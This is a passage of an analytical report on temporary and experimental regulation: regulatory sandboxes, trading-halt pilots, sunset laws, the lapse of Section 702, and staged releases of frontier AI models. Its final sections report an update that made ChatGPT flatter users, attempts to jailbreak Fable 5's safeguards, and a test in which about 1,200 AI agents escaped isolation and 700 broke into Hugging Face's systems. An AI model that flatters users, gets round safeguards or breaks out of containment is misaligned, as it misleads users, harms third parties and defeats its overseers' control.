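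Few companies in a sandbox have published figures this specific, but the figures have limits. Upstart ran the comparison itself, using a hypothetical traditional model rather than a rival lender's. The figures cover approvals and prices but not how many of the extra borrowers repaid, which matters because approval may harm someone who can't afford the loan.

After a student borrowers' group accused Upstart of charging graduates of historically black colleges more, the company agreed with civil-rights advocates to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending. In a later review, published in November 2021, the firm reported that Upstart's model approved black applicants less often than white ones, and that the gap was large enough to justify looking for a less discriminatory version. This is consistent with the rise in approvals, because a model can approve more people in every group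 than its predecessor and still leave a large gap between groups. The two reviews also covered different periods and versions of the model.

The bureau renewed the letter in November 2020 for another three years. In April 2022 Upstart proposed significant changes to the model, including many new variables, and the bureau replied that it would need time to review them. Upstart asked to leave the arrangement instead, and the bureau ended the letter in June, almost 18 months early. Upstart lost its protection, and the bureau stopped receiving regular reports on a model that was still in use. A plan for future changes, like those the FDA approves for medical devices, might have kept both sides in the arrangement.

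The bureau let its policies on no-action letters and its main sandbox expire that September. *Experimenting with experimentation* (Brennen and Perault, 2024) reports that the bureau had concluded that the policies did not promote innovation that benefits consumers and were not transparent enough. *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes* (Nabil, 2024) attributes the expiry to a lack of interest under the Biden administration. Nabil adds that no-action letters were never a proper sandbox, because they involved no close, continuous supervision and the bureau didn't use them to adjust the rules for everyone. Upstart's reporting duties came closer to supervision than Nabil's account suggests, but they ended once the company no longer found the letter worthwhile.

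### Trading halts after the flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a penny. Five weeks later the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, approved a six-month pilot in which exchanges would stop trading a large company's shares for five minutes if their price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes.

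The SEC extended the pilot several times and widened it to nearly all listed shares. In April 2013 a more refined system called "limit up, limit down" began to replace it. Exchanges calculate the average price of a share over the previous five minutes and block trades too far above or below it. For most large companies, the limit is normally 5 per cent either way. If the market stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. This system also began as a one-year pilot. The SEC extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in April 2019, almost nine years after the crash.

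The pilot produced evidence, especially on 24 August 2015, when a sudden fall in the market set off 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and funds. Many funds stopped trading, reopened at poor prices and stopped again. The exchanges then changed how they calculate the price limits at the start of the day and how they restart trading after a halt. These changes were improvements, and the exchanges might have found the faults much later without the data that the pilot required.

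The evidence could not show whether halts made markets better off, because the rules covered every share on the exchanges after the phase-in, which left no control group, and because the crashes they guard against are rare. A related pilot, which stops trading across the whole market after a 7 per cent fall, ran for almost seven years before its first halt, in March 2020. The SEC made that pilot permanent in 2022.

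Another SEC pilot used a control group to test a rule change. From October 2016, the SEC required shares of about 1,200 smaller companies to be quoted in steps of five cents instead of one, while similar shares kept the old rule. Supporters hoped that wider steps would encourage dealers to trade these shares. Researchers found that trading them became more expensive for many investors, and the pilot ended on schedule after two years.

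Evidence therefore improved the design of the trading halts, but officials kept them largely out of habit. By 2019 exchanges and brokers had built the limits into their systems, and any official who removed them could expect to be blamed for the next crash. Keeping them may still have been right, because a mistaken five-minute pause does limited damage and an uncontrolled crash can do a great deal, so weak evidence can be enough. But this argument was as good in 2010 as in 2019 and doesn't depend on the pilot's findings.

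### Moscow's five-year regime

In April 2020, Russia passed an experimental AI law that covered Moscow for five years from 1 July. Companies that joined a register could use anonymised personal data to develop AI under conditions that the city government set. Combining enough anonymised records can often identify a person, so allowing this use carried a risk to privacy.

The law was meant to improve residents' lives, make government and business more efficient, and prepare for general regulation of AI. None of these aims is a success criterion. The city set the conditions of the experiment and also had an interest in the outcome, because it ran one of the world's largest networks of surveillance cameras with facial recognition.

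The Moscow experiment's original term ended in mid-2025. Almost a year earlier, in August 2024, Russia had already adopted the experiment's central idea nationally, in a law that lets the government require companies to hand over anonymised personal data to a state system, where approved users can work with it to develop AI. The law took effect in September 2025. The experiment's full results therefore can't have informed the decision to adopt it.

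A more general Russian law, also from 2020, allows experimental regimes for other digital technologies, such as driverless vehicles. In 2024 parliament added a requirement to insure against harm from AI in these experiments and a commission to investigate any harm. Both would have been useful from the start, since a regulator can learn from an investigation even when an experiment has no control group.

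### Sandboxes and real-world tests under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act originally gave every member state until 2 August 2026 to set up at least one AI sandbox. Amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 moved this deadline to 2 August 2027 and postponed the main duties for high-risk uses such as policing, hiring and credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Countries that open their sandboxes early, as Spain did, could use the extra time to find out which of those duties work before companies have to comply.

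A company that finishes a sandbox receives an exit report. Authorities must take the report into account when they check the product, but it doesn't create a presumption that the product complies with the Act. Tests in real conditions outside a sandbox can last six months and be extended by up to six more. The company normally needs informed consent from the people involved, and it can start the test only if the system's decisions can be reversed or disregarded, a condition that few other rules on trials impose.

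Ruschemeier (2025), in *Experimental regulation for AI governance with regulatory sandboxes*, suspects that companies may prefer these tests to sandboxes, which require them to cooperate closely with the supervisory authority. She cites an analysis by Nathan Genicot and Thiago Guimaraes Moraes, who think the tests do little for regulatory learning and serve mainly as a last step before a product goes on sale.

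Police and border authorities can test an AI system without the consent of the people involved if asking for it would make the test impossible, neither the test nor its outcome harms those people, and the authorities delete the personal data afterwards. They register their tests in a part of the EU database that the public can't see. They can reuse personal data from criminal investigations in a sandbox only if a specific law allows it.

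The ban on harm would greatly limit a trial of face matching at a railway station, because stopping an innocent traveller is an irreversible harm. Without travellers' consent, police could run the software in the background and check its matches later, but they couldn't act on its alerts. Like a laboratory test, such a trial would measure errors but not how officers respond to alerts.

In *Regulatory sandboxes in law enforcement*, Kolain (2025) argues that police should make more use of sandboxes. His example begins in 2023, when journalists used a commercial face-search tool to find pictures of Daniela Klette, a suspected left-wing terrorist whom the German police had sought for decades. After an attack in Solingen in 2024, the government proposed letting the authorities compare faces with pictures on the internet. The upper chamber rejected the powers for the federal police, but similar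 powers for the migration authorities became law. Kolain expects the courts to examine them, and warns that the authorities may by then have bought an expensive system they can't lawfully use.

Kolain would have officials, developers and legislators first work out the software and the law together in a sandbox. This could spare Germany the legal trouble that French cities had with their video-analysis software. But he also suggests that participating companies could expect a strong position when the police later buy a system. That would help attract companies, but it would also tie the police to a supplier before the trial had shown whether they should buy anything. A fairer contract would pay the company for the test and then open the purchase to all bidders.

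### What experimental regimes owe the public

Like Ranchordás, Ruschemeier holds that what authorities learn from a sandbox justifies treating selected companies differently. Helping companies innovate isn't enough by itself, and the public cost is justified only if better regulation is a serious aim. She therefore wants authorities to have a systematic way of turning findings into rules. She would bar the largest technology companies from sandboxes, since they can afford their own lawyers and tests.

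Some sandboxes meet this standard at least in part. A recent group of British firms that intend to issue stablecoins, digital tokens tied to an ordinary currency, is testing how the FCA's proposed rules would work in practice. The tests were meant to provide evidence for the final policy, according to the FCA's *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026). France's data protection authority worked with the national employment agency on a language model for jobseekers, then published recommendations for standard prompts that discourage users from entering personal details and for filters that block sensitive terms, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* describes. Utah's AI office, which later waived rules for prescription renewals, spent its first months on mental health, and the legislature then passed a law on mental-health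 chatbots.

Critics answer that regulators may learn mainly what companies want them to. Officials in a sandbox depend on the firms for information and often for signs that the programme is succeeding, so they may find it awkward to tell a participant that its product should not exist. Ruschemeier cites a study of the Brazilian central bank's sandbox by Lucas Costa dos Anjos and Pablo Leurquin, who warn that a regulator may lose expertise if it leaves the initiative to companies. Established companies benefited more than start-ups from the Brazilian sandbox.

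Brennen and Perault describe a related charge that critics have made against the British sandbox, "riskwashing", in which a regulator makes a product look less risky by assessing it only superficially. The funding study gives this some support, because investors responded to admission itself. But it doesn't show that the FCA's checks were superficial, and investors may have been right to see them as a good sign.

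The strongest evidence that defenders of sandboxes have is access for small firms. The benefits that Cornelli and colleagues measured went mostly to small and young firms, and the FCA reports that 92 per cent of the firms using its innovation services in 2026 were doing so for the first time. But a place in a sandbox is valuable partly because other firms don't get one. Brian Knight and Trace Mitchell, in the Mercatus Center's *The Sandbox Paradox*, warn of favouritism and propose that regulators admit as many qualified firms as possible. That would make selection fairer and the results more representative, though each firm would get less supervision. Sandboxes in American states have often had the opposite problem of attracting hardly any firms.

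Publishing results from a sandbox mainly helps the public learn from it, which is a separate matter from whether small firms benefit. Norway's data protection authority grants no exemptions in its AI sandbox, chooses projects partly for their value to others and publishes a report on each. This is unusually open, but by late 2025 none of the reports had clearly recommended a ban. The authority may have chosen good projects, or prohibition may rarely come up because the sandbox relies on advice and dialogue.

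Leaving out failed tests can seriously mislead other firms and regulators. Suppose 20 firms test AI advisers, and eight stop early because customers received bad advice. If the regulator describes only the 12 completed tests, readers will think the technology worked every time, when it failed in 40 per cent of cases. Medical researchers had the same problem and now register trials before starting them, so that others can notice when results never appear.

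Sandboxes rarely have such a register. The FCA lists accepted firms only once they begin testing, so a firm that gives up during preparation never appears. Under the AI Act, an exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree, and details of a test outside a sandbox stay confidential unless the company consents. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, but an authority can publish the purpose of a test, its success criterion and whether the system met it without revealing how the system works. The Act already requires authorities to publish annual reports on their sandboxes, or summaries of those reports, covering incidents and lessons learned, and authorities could include this information there.

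## How often expiry dates in law take effect

The French experiment with video analysis and the American pilot programs for trading halts both outlasted their first expiry dates. Two cases can't show how often this happens, and good counts are rare. The best counts cover American state agencies.

### Agencies that close unless legislators act

In 1976 Colorado passed the first state sunset law, under which agencies close on a set date unless the legislature votes to keep them. By 1982, 36 states had passed similar laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. The US Senate voted 87 to 1 for a bill that would have required a review of most federal programmes at least every ten years, but the bill never became law.

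*The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982) reports the results of a questionnaire answered by 35 states. Those states had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies since 1976. They closed almost one in five, changed about one in three and kept the rest, just under half, with little or no change. These figures may overstate the effect of sunset laws, because officials responsible for the reviews supplied the answers and the report came from Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted sunset laws from the start.

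States soon closed fewer agencies each year. *Termination, Innovation and the American States* (Daniels, 1994) cites totals of 271 closures by 1982 and 325 by January 1989. If the two surveys counted the same way, states closed about 45 agencies a year in the first six years and about eight a year in the next seven. The first reviews may have removed the agencies that hardly anyone would miss. Some states also created agencies as they closed others. Florida ended 90 under its sunset law and set up 104 new ones.

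Many states later gave up sunset reviews. *Sunset Commissions* (Center for Effective Government, 2006) describes a 2001 survey to which 45 states replied. Of these, 32 had adopted a sunset process at some point, but only 16 still had one. South Carolina had dropped its programme in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than the state gained by closing agencies.

The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 603 reviews since 1977. After these reviews, the state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (7 per cent of reviews) and another 54 whose work it transferred or merged (9 per cent). The share of agencies that eventually close must be higher, because most come up for review again after 12 years. An agency with a 7 per cent risk of outright abolition at each review would have about a 25 per cent chance of abolition over four reviews.

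Abolishing an agency may change little for the public. In 2025 Texas legislators declined to pass the bill that would have continued the Texas Lottery Commission, so the agency closed. A separate law moved the lottery and charity bingo to the state's licensing department, and Texans could still buy tickets. Similarly, if a city closed the police unit that runs a face-matching tool and gave the tool to another unit, a count of abolitions would include the closure, but the people being scanned would notice no difference.

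Agencies also close without sunset reviews. Lewis, a political scientist, found that 62 per cent of the US federal agencies created since 1946 no longer existed by 1997, often after their opponents won power. The Mercatus Center notes that Congress has generally been reluctant to use sunset provisions. The federal figure means that some of the agencies in the state totals would have closed anyway. It doesn't show that sunset reviews are useless, because it covers up to half a century and may be based on a different definition of an agency's ending.

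### Temporary laws

Counts of temporary laws are scarcer. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) studied those passed by Israel's parliament and found that most had expired, contrary to the usual assumption that legislators nearly always renew them. Temporary laws had also risen from 3.5 per cent of all laws in the first parliament to 15.4 per cent in the nineteenth. But a law can expire without legislators having rejected it. One written for a single emergency may lapse because the emergency is over, without anyone deciding whether it worked.

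American tax law gives the opposite impression. According to *Lasting Legislation*, the number of federal tax provisions with expiry dates grew from fewer than two dozen in the early 1990s to more than 100 at the beginning of the century. Congress renewed several of the most important ones at the end of 2010. It had often set the dates for budgetary reasons. If a tax cut costs $10 billion a year and expires after two years, its official cost over ten years is $20 billion instead of $100 billion, even if everyone expects Congress to renew it. Viswanathan's *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code* argues that legislators used such dates to pass laws that were really permanent.

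| Source | What it counts | Ended | Continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephens, 35 states, 1976–1981 | Nearly 1,500 agencies reviewed | Almost one in five | A third with changes, just under half with few or none |
| Sunset Advisory Commission, Texas, since 1977 | 603 reviews | 7% outright, 9% with their work moved | No breakdown |
| Bar-Siman-Tov, Israel | Temporary laws | Most | A minority |
| Lewis, federal agencies, 1946–1997 | Agencies, whether or not they had an expiry date | 62% | 38% |

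There appears to be no comparable count for US federal legislation as a whole, for the European Union, for most European parliaments, or for laws that permit surveillance or the use of AI. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation* says that American legislatures rubber-stamped most sunset legislation of the late 1970s. The state survey doesn't support that claim for agencies, since more than half of them were closed or changed. It could still be true of powers that a police force or an intelligence service wants to keep, which differ greatly from the licensing boards that most states reviewed first.

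### Section 702 and the 2026 deadlines

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let American intelligence agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from phone and internet companies, without a separate court order for each person. The agencies also collect what Americans say or write to those foreigners. Privacy advocates want them to get a warrant before searching that material for a particular American. Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date, renewed it in 2012 and 2018, extended it by four months in the annual defence bill in December 2023, and renewed it again in 2024.

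The next deadline was 20 April 2026. President Trump wanted an 18-month extension, citing military operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Leaves Contentious Spy Law on the Brink of Expiration*, 2026). Republican defections defeated both that proposal and a five-year one (WYSU, 2026). After a late-night scramble in the House (PBS, *Senate extends controversial surveillance program used by U.S. spy agencies*, 2026), Congress moved the deadline to 30 April.

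The House then passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate declined to take it up. Instead, both chambers approved a second short extension hours before the deadline, by 261 votes to 111 in the House (The Washington Times, 2026). It ran to 12 June. On 11 June the House failed to pass another, and Section 702 lapsed the following night for the first time.

The surveillance continued after the law lapsed. A special court approves the programme's rules for up to a year at a time, and it had last done so in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that under the 2008 law, existing approvals and orders to companies remain in force until their own expiry dates. The agencies can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after the lapse. Companies can challenge the orders in court, but the government can still enforce them. The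 special court upheld an order to a company in 2008, after an earlier temporary surveillance law had expired.

The lapse has been explained more by politics than by the programme's results. *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (Techdirt, 2026) attributes it to Trump's attempt to tie renewal to a voting bill he couldn't get through Congress. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies. Both accounts can be true because the Republican majority was divided and needed Democratic votes.

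In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore Section 702. Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to restore it before the newly elected Congress took office. On 18 November it was still undecided whether the defence bill would include the restoration, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

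### Why Section 215 stayed expired

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act let the FBI obtain business records with a secret court order. The National Security Agency (NSA) used it for years to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress extended Section 215 several times, let it lapse briefly in June 2015 and then restored it without the bulk collection. In late 2019, Congress extended it by three months in a budget bill. It lapsed again in March 2020. The House and the Senate passed different versions of a renewal, but the House dropped the matter after Trump threatened a veto, and Congress did not restore the power.

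The pressure to restore Section 702 is much stronger than it was for Section 215. The agencies' dependence on each power explains this difference better than divided majorities, which caused both powers to lapse. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702, according to Michigan Public (2026). By contrast, the NSA had already shut down its remaining phone-records programme under Section 215 in 2019. An oversight board found that this programme had cost about $100 million over four years and had only twice produced information that the FBI didn't already have.

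The FBI could also replace Section 215 with grand jury subpoenas, administrative demands for some kinds of record, and an older, narrower records law. It could keep using the expired power in investigations already under way. Once the approvals under Section 702 run out, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, so individual orders could replace only a small part of the programme.

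Courts also treated the two powers differently. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Section 215 did not allow the bulk collection of phone records, which made it hard to argue for renewing the power unchanged. Judges have also found serious violations under Section 702, and one ruled that searching for an American's messages without a warrant had breached the Constitution, but the special court has kept approving the programme as a whole. The Section 702 rulings gave reformers a reason to demand a warrant rule, but gave Congress no clear reason to end the programme.

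### When the expiring law is a restriction

California's three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras lapsed at the start of 2023, and a bill to restore it failed. The lapse probably changed little at first, because Axon, the leading American maker of body cameras, had decided in 2019 not to offer face matching on them, on the advice of its ethics board. But Axon could reverse that decision without a legislature's approval, and in December 2025 it began testing face matching on body cameras with the police in Edmonton, Canada.

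Italy's parliament suspended the use of cameras with facial recognition in public places in December 2021. The moratorium covered private companies as well as public authorities, and was to end when parliament passed a law on the subject or at the end of 2023, whichever came first. Courts were exempt, and so were the police if the data protection authority approved a particular use. The data protection authority applied the moratorium in November 2022, when it opened an inquiry into plans for facial recognition in the city of Lecce.

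Parliament had not passed the promised law by 2023, so it extended the moratorium to the end of 2025 in a decree that also dealt with the management of public bodies and social projects. Supporters of a restriction can therefore use an unrelated bill as easily as supporters of surveillance can. The extension again gave legislators time to write permanent rules but did not require anyone to gather evidence for them.

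Expiry would matter less in Italy than it did in California. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for a few purposes that national law must authorise. Private companies still have to comply with European data protection law. When California's ban on police use expired, no similar state-wide ban remained.

*US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) reports that a US bill of September 2026 would require explicit authorisation from Congress for federal biometric systems. If legislators couldn't agree, agencies would have to do without the technology, whereas in California disagreement ended the restriction.

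The federal bill's default also has a drawback, because a Congress that can't agree on renewing Section 702 might fail to authorise a biometric system that works well and harms nobody. Waiting for a vote would do little harm if the system only shortened a queue at an office, but the delay could be serious if it identified disaster victims. Congress could also grant authorisation in a few lines of a defence or budget bill, so the requirement would guarantee a vote but not a proper debate.

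### How renewals happen

Laws are often renewed because their evaluation is late or missing. The French committee reported less than three months before the first expiry date, and nobody had specified what result would end the experiment. Almost half of the state officials Stephens surveyed said they lacked good measures of what agencies achieved. Frazier warns that legislators may win over a bill's opponents by promising a faithful review that then leaves out critical information. Frazier suggests that university law centres could help set the criteria and then assess AI laws independently. This would help only if the centres collected data from the start, because a study commissioned in the last year can't recover data that wasn't collected earlier.

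Attaching an extension to an unrelated bill makes it easier to pass, because opponents must then vote against the rest of the bill too. Congress extended Section 702 through a defence bill and Section 215 through a budget bill. In November 2026, 27 organisations asked congressional leaders not to use the defence bill again, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). The US Constitution has no rule like the one that blocked France's extension in a transport bill, so members of Congress have to keep extensions out of unrelated bills themselves.

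Arrangements that outlast a law reduce the pressure to decide whether to renew it. Section 702's court approvals gave the agencies nine more months, during which their supporters could try again. Texas lets an abolished agency continue for up to a year, which helps it finish its work in an orderly way, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025). A software contract that outlasts the law could have a similar effect, because having to pay for an unused tool is an argument for renewal. This risk is plausible but has little evidence behind it, since none of the renewals described here clearly depended on a contract.

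Governments also cite new events as reasons for renewal, as Trump did with Iran and the French government did with the 2030 Winter Olympics. Such an event may create a real need for surveillance, but it is not evidence that the existing system meets that need. Legislators could grant a short extension tied to the event, provided they also required the measurements that the first trial lacked.

Often, few people other than organised interests take part in the hearings. Seventy per cent of the states in the 1982 survey reported an average audience of 25 or fewer at public hearings on agencies, and a third of respondents said they heard only from the licensed professions. Pressure from professional associations was the main reason legislators rejected the evaluators' advice. Olson's theory of organised interests would predict this.

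### What has enforced an end

In these cases, powers have ended more often because of disagreement than because they were found not to work. Section 702 and Section 215 lapsed after Congress failed to agree on terms, and a court struck out the extension that would have revived the French permission. Deadlock is a poor way to sort good systems from bad ones, because a useful power can lapse over a dispute about an appointment or a voting bill.

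Elections can have the same effect. The Sedition Act of 1798, which made some criticism of the government a crime, was due to expire at the end of President John Adams's term. Adams lost the election of 1800, and the new majority did not want to renew the act. Lewis found that federal agencies are at greater risk after their opponents gain power, which suggests that an expiry date soon after an election gives a new majority more influence than one just before it.

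The Texas process depends less on such accidents. Staff begin reviewing agencies more than a year before the legislature meets, publish a report on each one and hold a public hearing before legislators vote. The first question is whether the state still needs the agency. The commission has its own staff and a fixed timetable, so an agency can't delay the review by producing its figures late. Few agencies close outright even in Texas, and some, such as the river authorities, are reviewed but can't be abolished through the process.

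### Whether renewal shows that a measure works

Legislators may renew a law because it works. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) argued that recent reforms to the programme were working and that no other American intelligence tool had such extensive oversight. If most temporary measures are worth keeping, a well-run legislature should renew most of them.

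Renewal is stronger evidence that a measure works when legislators let more of the failures expire. Suppose half of all measures work, and legislators renew 95 per cent of those. If they also renew 80 per cent of the failures, a renewed measure has a 54 per cent chance of working, barely higher than the 50 per cent chance for any measure before the vote. If they renew only 30 per cent of the failures, the chance rises to 76 per cent. Nobody has measured these rates for surveillance powers, because that would require an independent judgement, before each vote, of whether the power works.

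Texas comes closer to the second case, but perhaps not by much. Since 2001 its legislature has turned 80 per cent of the commission's recommendations into law, so the reviews clearly influence what happens. But ten of the commission's 12 members are legislators, who are unlikely to recommend much that their colleagues would reject. Most recommendations would also change an agency rather than close it.

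The 60 per cent figure for Section 702 measures how much the agencies use the programme, but without it they might have got some of the same information from other sources. The federal privacy oversight board provides stronger support. It examined classified cases and concluded in 2023 that the programme was valuable, though a majority of its members wanted a court to approve access to Americans' messages. The programme may therefore deserve renewal, but Congress's past renewals add little to the case.

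The June lapse hasn't tested the programme's value either, because collection never stopped. If Congress does nothing by 17 March 2027, the agencies will have to rely on individual orders. An evaluator with access to their records could then compare what they learned before and after that date. The comparison would be imperfect, since events abroad also change what there is to learn.

Expiry dates can be useful even when lawmakers are unlikely to refuse renewal, because opponents can demand changes in return for their votes. The 2015 deadline for Section 215 helped end the bulk collection of phone records. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it required FBI agents to get a supervisor's approval before searching for Americans' messages. About a third of the agencies in the 1982 survey survived in a changed form. For an AI system with both good and harmful uses, renewal with changes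 may be better than either abolition or simple renewal.

Texas recently began requiring its reviewers to examine whether an agency uses AI systems, how it oversees them and how they affect its work. This could reveal tools that legislators never voted on. But most reviews are 12 years apart, so an agency could buy a system, replace it several times and abandon it before any reviewer asked about it.

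## What staged releases of frontier models have taught

Without an expiry date to force a review of a frontier model, what its developer learns from real use has to influence the next stage of the release.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published the smallest of four sizes immediately, the next two in May and August, and the largest in November. Meanwhile, several universities studied the model under agreements with OpenAI.

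One of their results influenced the final stage. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from GPT-2. The average score was 6.07 out of 10 for the second-smallest version, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI wrote in November that the small final increase made it more inclined to publish the full model. Less reassuringly, the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, and OpenAI's detector caught only about 95 per cent of the largest version's texts, a rate the company thought too low to rely on alone.

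OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse during its staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, but the public had only the smaller versions until November. OpenAI had not said in advance what evidence would lead it to withhold the largest version. In August, two researchers from Brown University published their own model of the same size as the largest version, so a longer delay would have prevented little. Because OpenAI released the weights, it could pause between stages but could not recall a version it had already released.

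### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Automated tests and a small trial with users had looked good, and the company gave those results more weight than its expert testers' doubts.

OpenAI later explained that it had begun using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the company believed they had weakened the part of training that limited flattery. The trial with users also measured approval, so it was poorly suited to detecting a fault caused by seeking approval.

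Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if A/B tests with users looked good. It also promised to test for flattery, give more weight to experts' impressions and let volunteers try some updates early, but it did not publish a limit for acceptable flattery.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to only about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws, and the programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic said it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

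Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, confirmed Mythos Preview's abilities early on. AISI had built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten. Test results from one stage can therefore go out of date even if the developer never announces a new model.

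Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which produced 6,202 reports of severe flaws. Reviewers, most of them from independent firms, had checked 1,752 of these reports and found that 91 per cent described real flaws and 62 per cent described severe ones.

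Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 severe flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. The main lesson of the first stage was that AI had made flaws easy to find, but checking and fixing them still took scarce human work.

Outsiders could verify little of this at the time. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, and the software industry normally waits up to 90 days before disclosing one. But this also meant Anthropic held most of the evidence for its own decision about the next stage.

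In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) raised doubts about the figures after examining Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws almost five months after the programme began. The ledger contained 2,736 of the 26,153 findings. It listed 202 as fixed and 247 as withdrawn or duplicates, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as severe and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Garrity works for a security company that sells information about software flaws, but anyone can repeat the count. The model clearly finds real flaws, but its severity ratings are too high to use as a measure of success.

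### From defenders to the public

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The first stage shaped this expansion in two ways. The new organisations came from industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and health care. Anthropic also planned to shift its support from finding flaws to getting them fixed, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

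The same announcement, on 2 June, said that as far as Anthropic knew, no AI developer yet had safeguards good enough for a general release. On 9 June, Anthropic released the technology to the public and called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". The company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch, so the safeguards may have been nearly ready on 2 June. But it had never said what result would make them ready, and outsiders could not tell what had changed in a week.

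Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model in June, as *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains. The Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Everyone else could use Fable 5, which has separate AI systems that screen for risky requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Requests were passed on in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, including some harmless ones.

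The split made sense given Glasswing's results. Defenders were benefiting from the model, but most of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, and the split let defenders keep its full abilities without making them available to attackers. However, the partners used the model for the kind of work that Fable 5's safeguards block, so nine weeks of Glasswing provided almost no evidence on whether those safeguards would work.

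That evidence came from people Anthropic invited to attack the safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours, they found no universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as three per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 100 equally skilled attackers working full-time for a week would find about 12. AISI had also made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. Anthropic disclosed this and released the model anyway. It argued that nobody can rule out such methods, and that the aim is to make them slow and expensive enough for the company to notice in time.

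A dispute over the safeguards began within three days. Amazon researchers had reported a way to make Fable 5 identify some software flaws, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend both versions until the end of the month. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that several weaker models could find the same flaws. It still trained a new safeguard that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops harmless programming requests more often.

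Anthropic also promised to let government evaluators test both its models and their safeguards before future broad releases. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Ratings would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. If developers agreed beforehand which score should halt a release, the scale could become a stopping rule. The first draft includes a promise of immediate countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks, but no score that would halt a release.

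In a sceptical briefing for company boards, Ottenheimer (2026) wrote that a fuller account of Glasswing was due on 6 July and advised against relying on Anthropic's claims until then. The public release came four weeks before that date, so Anthropic decided to release before the report, as many British governments have done with their pilots.

### GPT-5.6 and an accident in testing

In late June the US government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners. This was the first time it had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) noted. OpenAI agreed, and customers needed government clearance to use the model, Fortune (2026) reported. About 20 organisations got access. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and did not name the organisations or say what kind they were,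 according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July with the government's approval.

The restricted stage lasted 13 days. Without knowing who took part, outsiders can't judge whether it could have revealed anything. The government had no formal power to require it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, explains that the delay depended on voluntary agreements, and that an executive order from early June expressly avoids requiring government permission for new models.

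Limits on outside customers can't prevent accidents during a developer's own tests. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when about 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate. They reached the open internet, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AISI had a similar incident during a test of Mythos 5.

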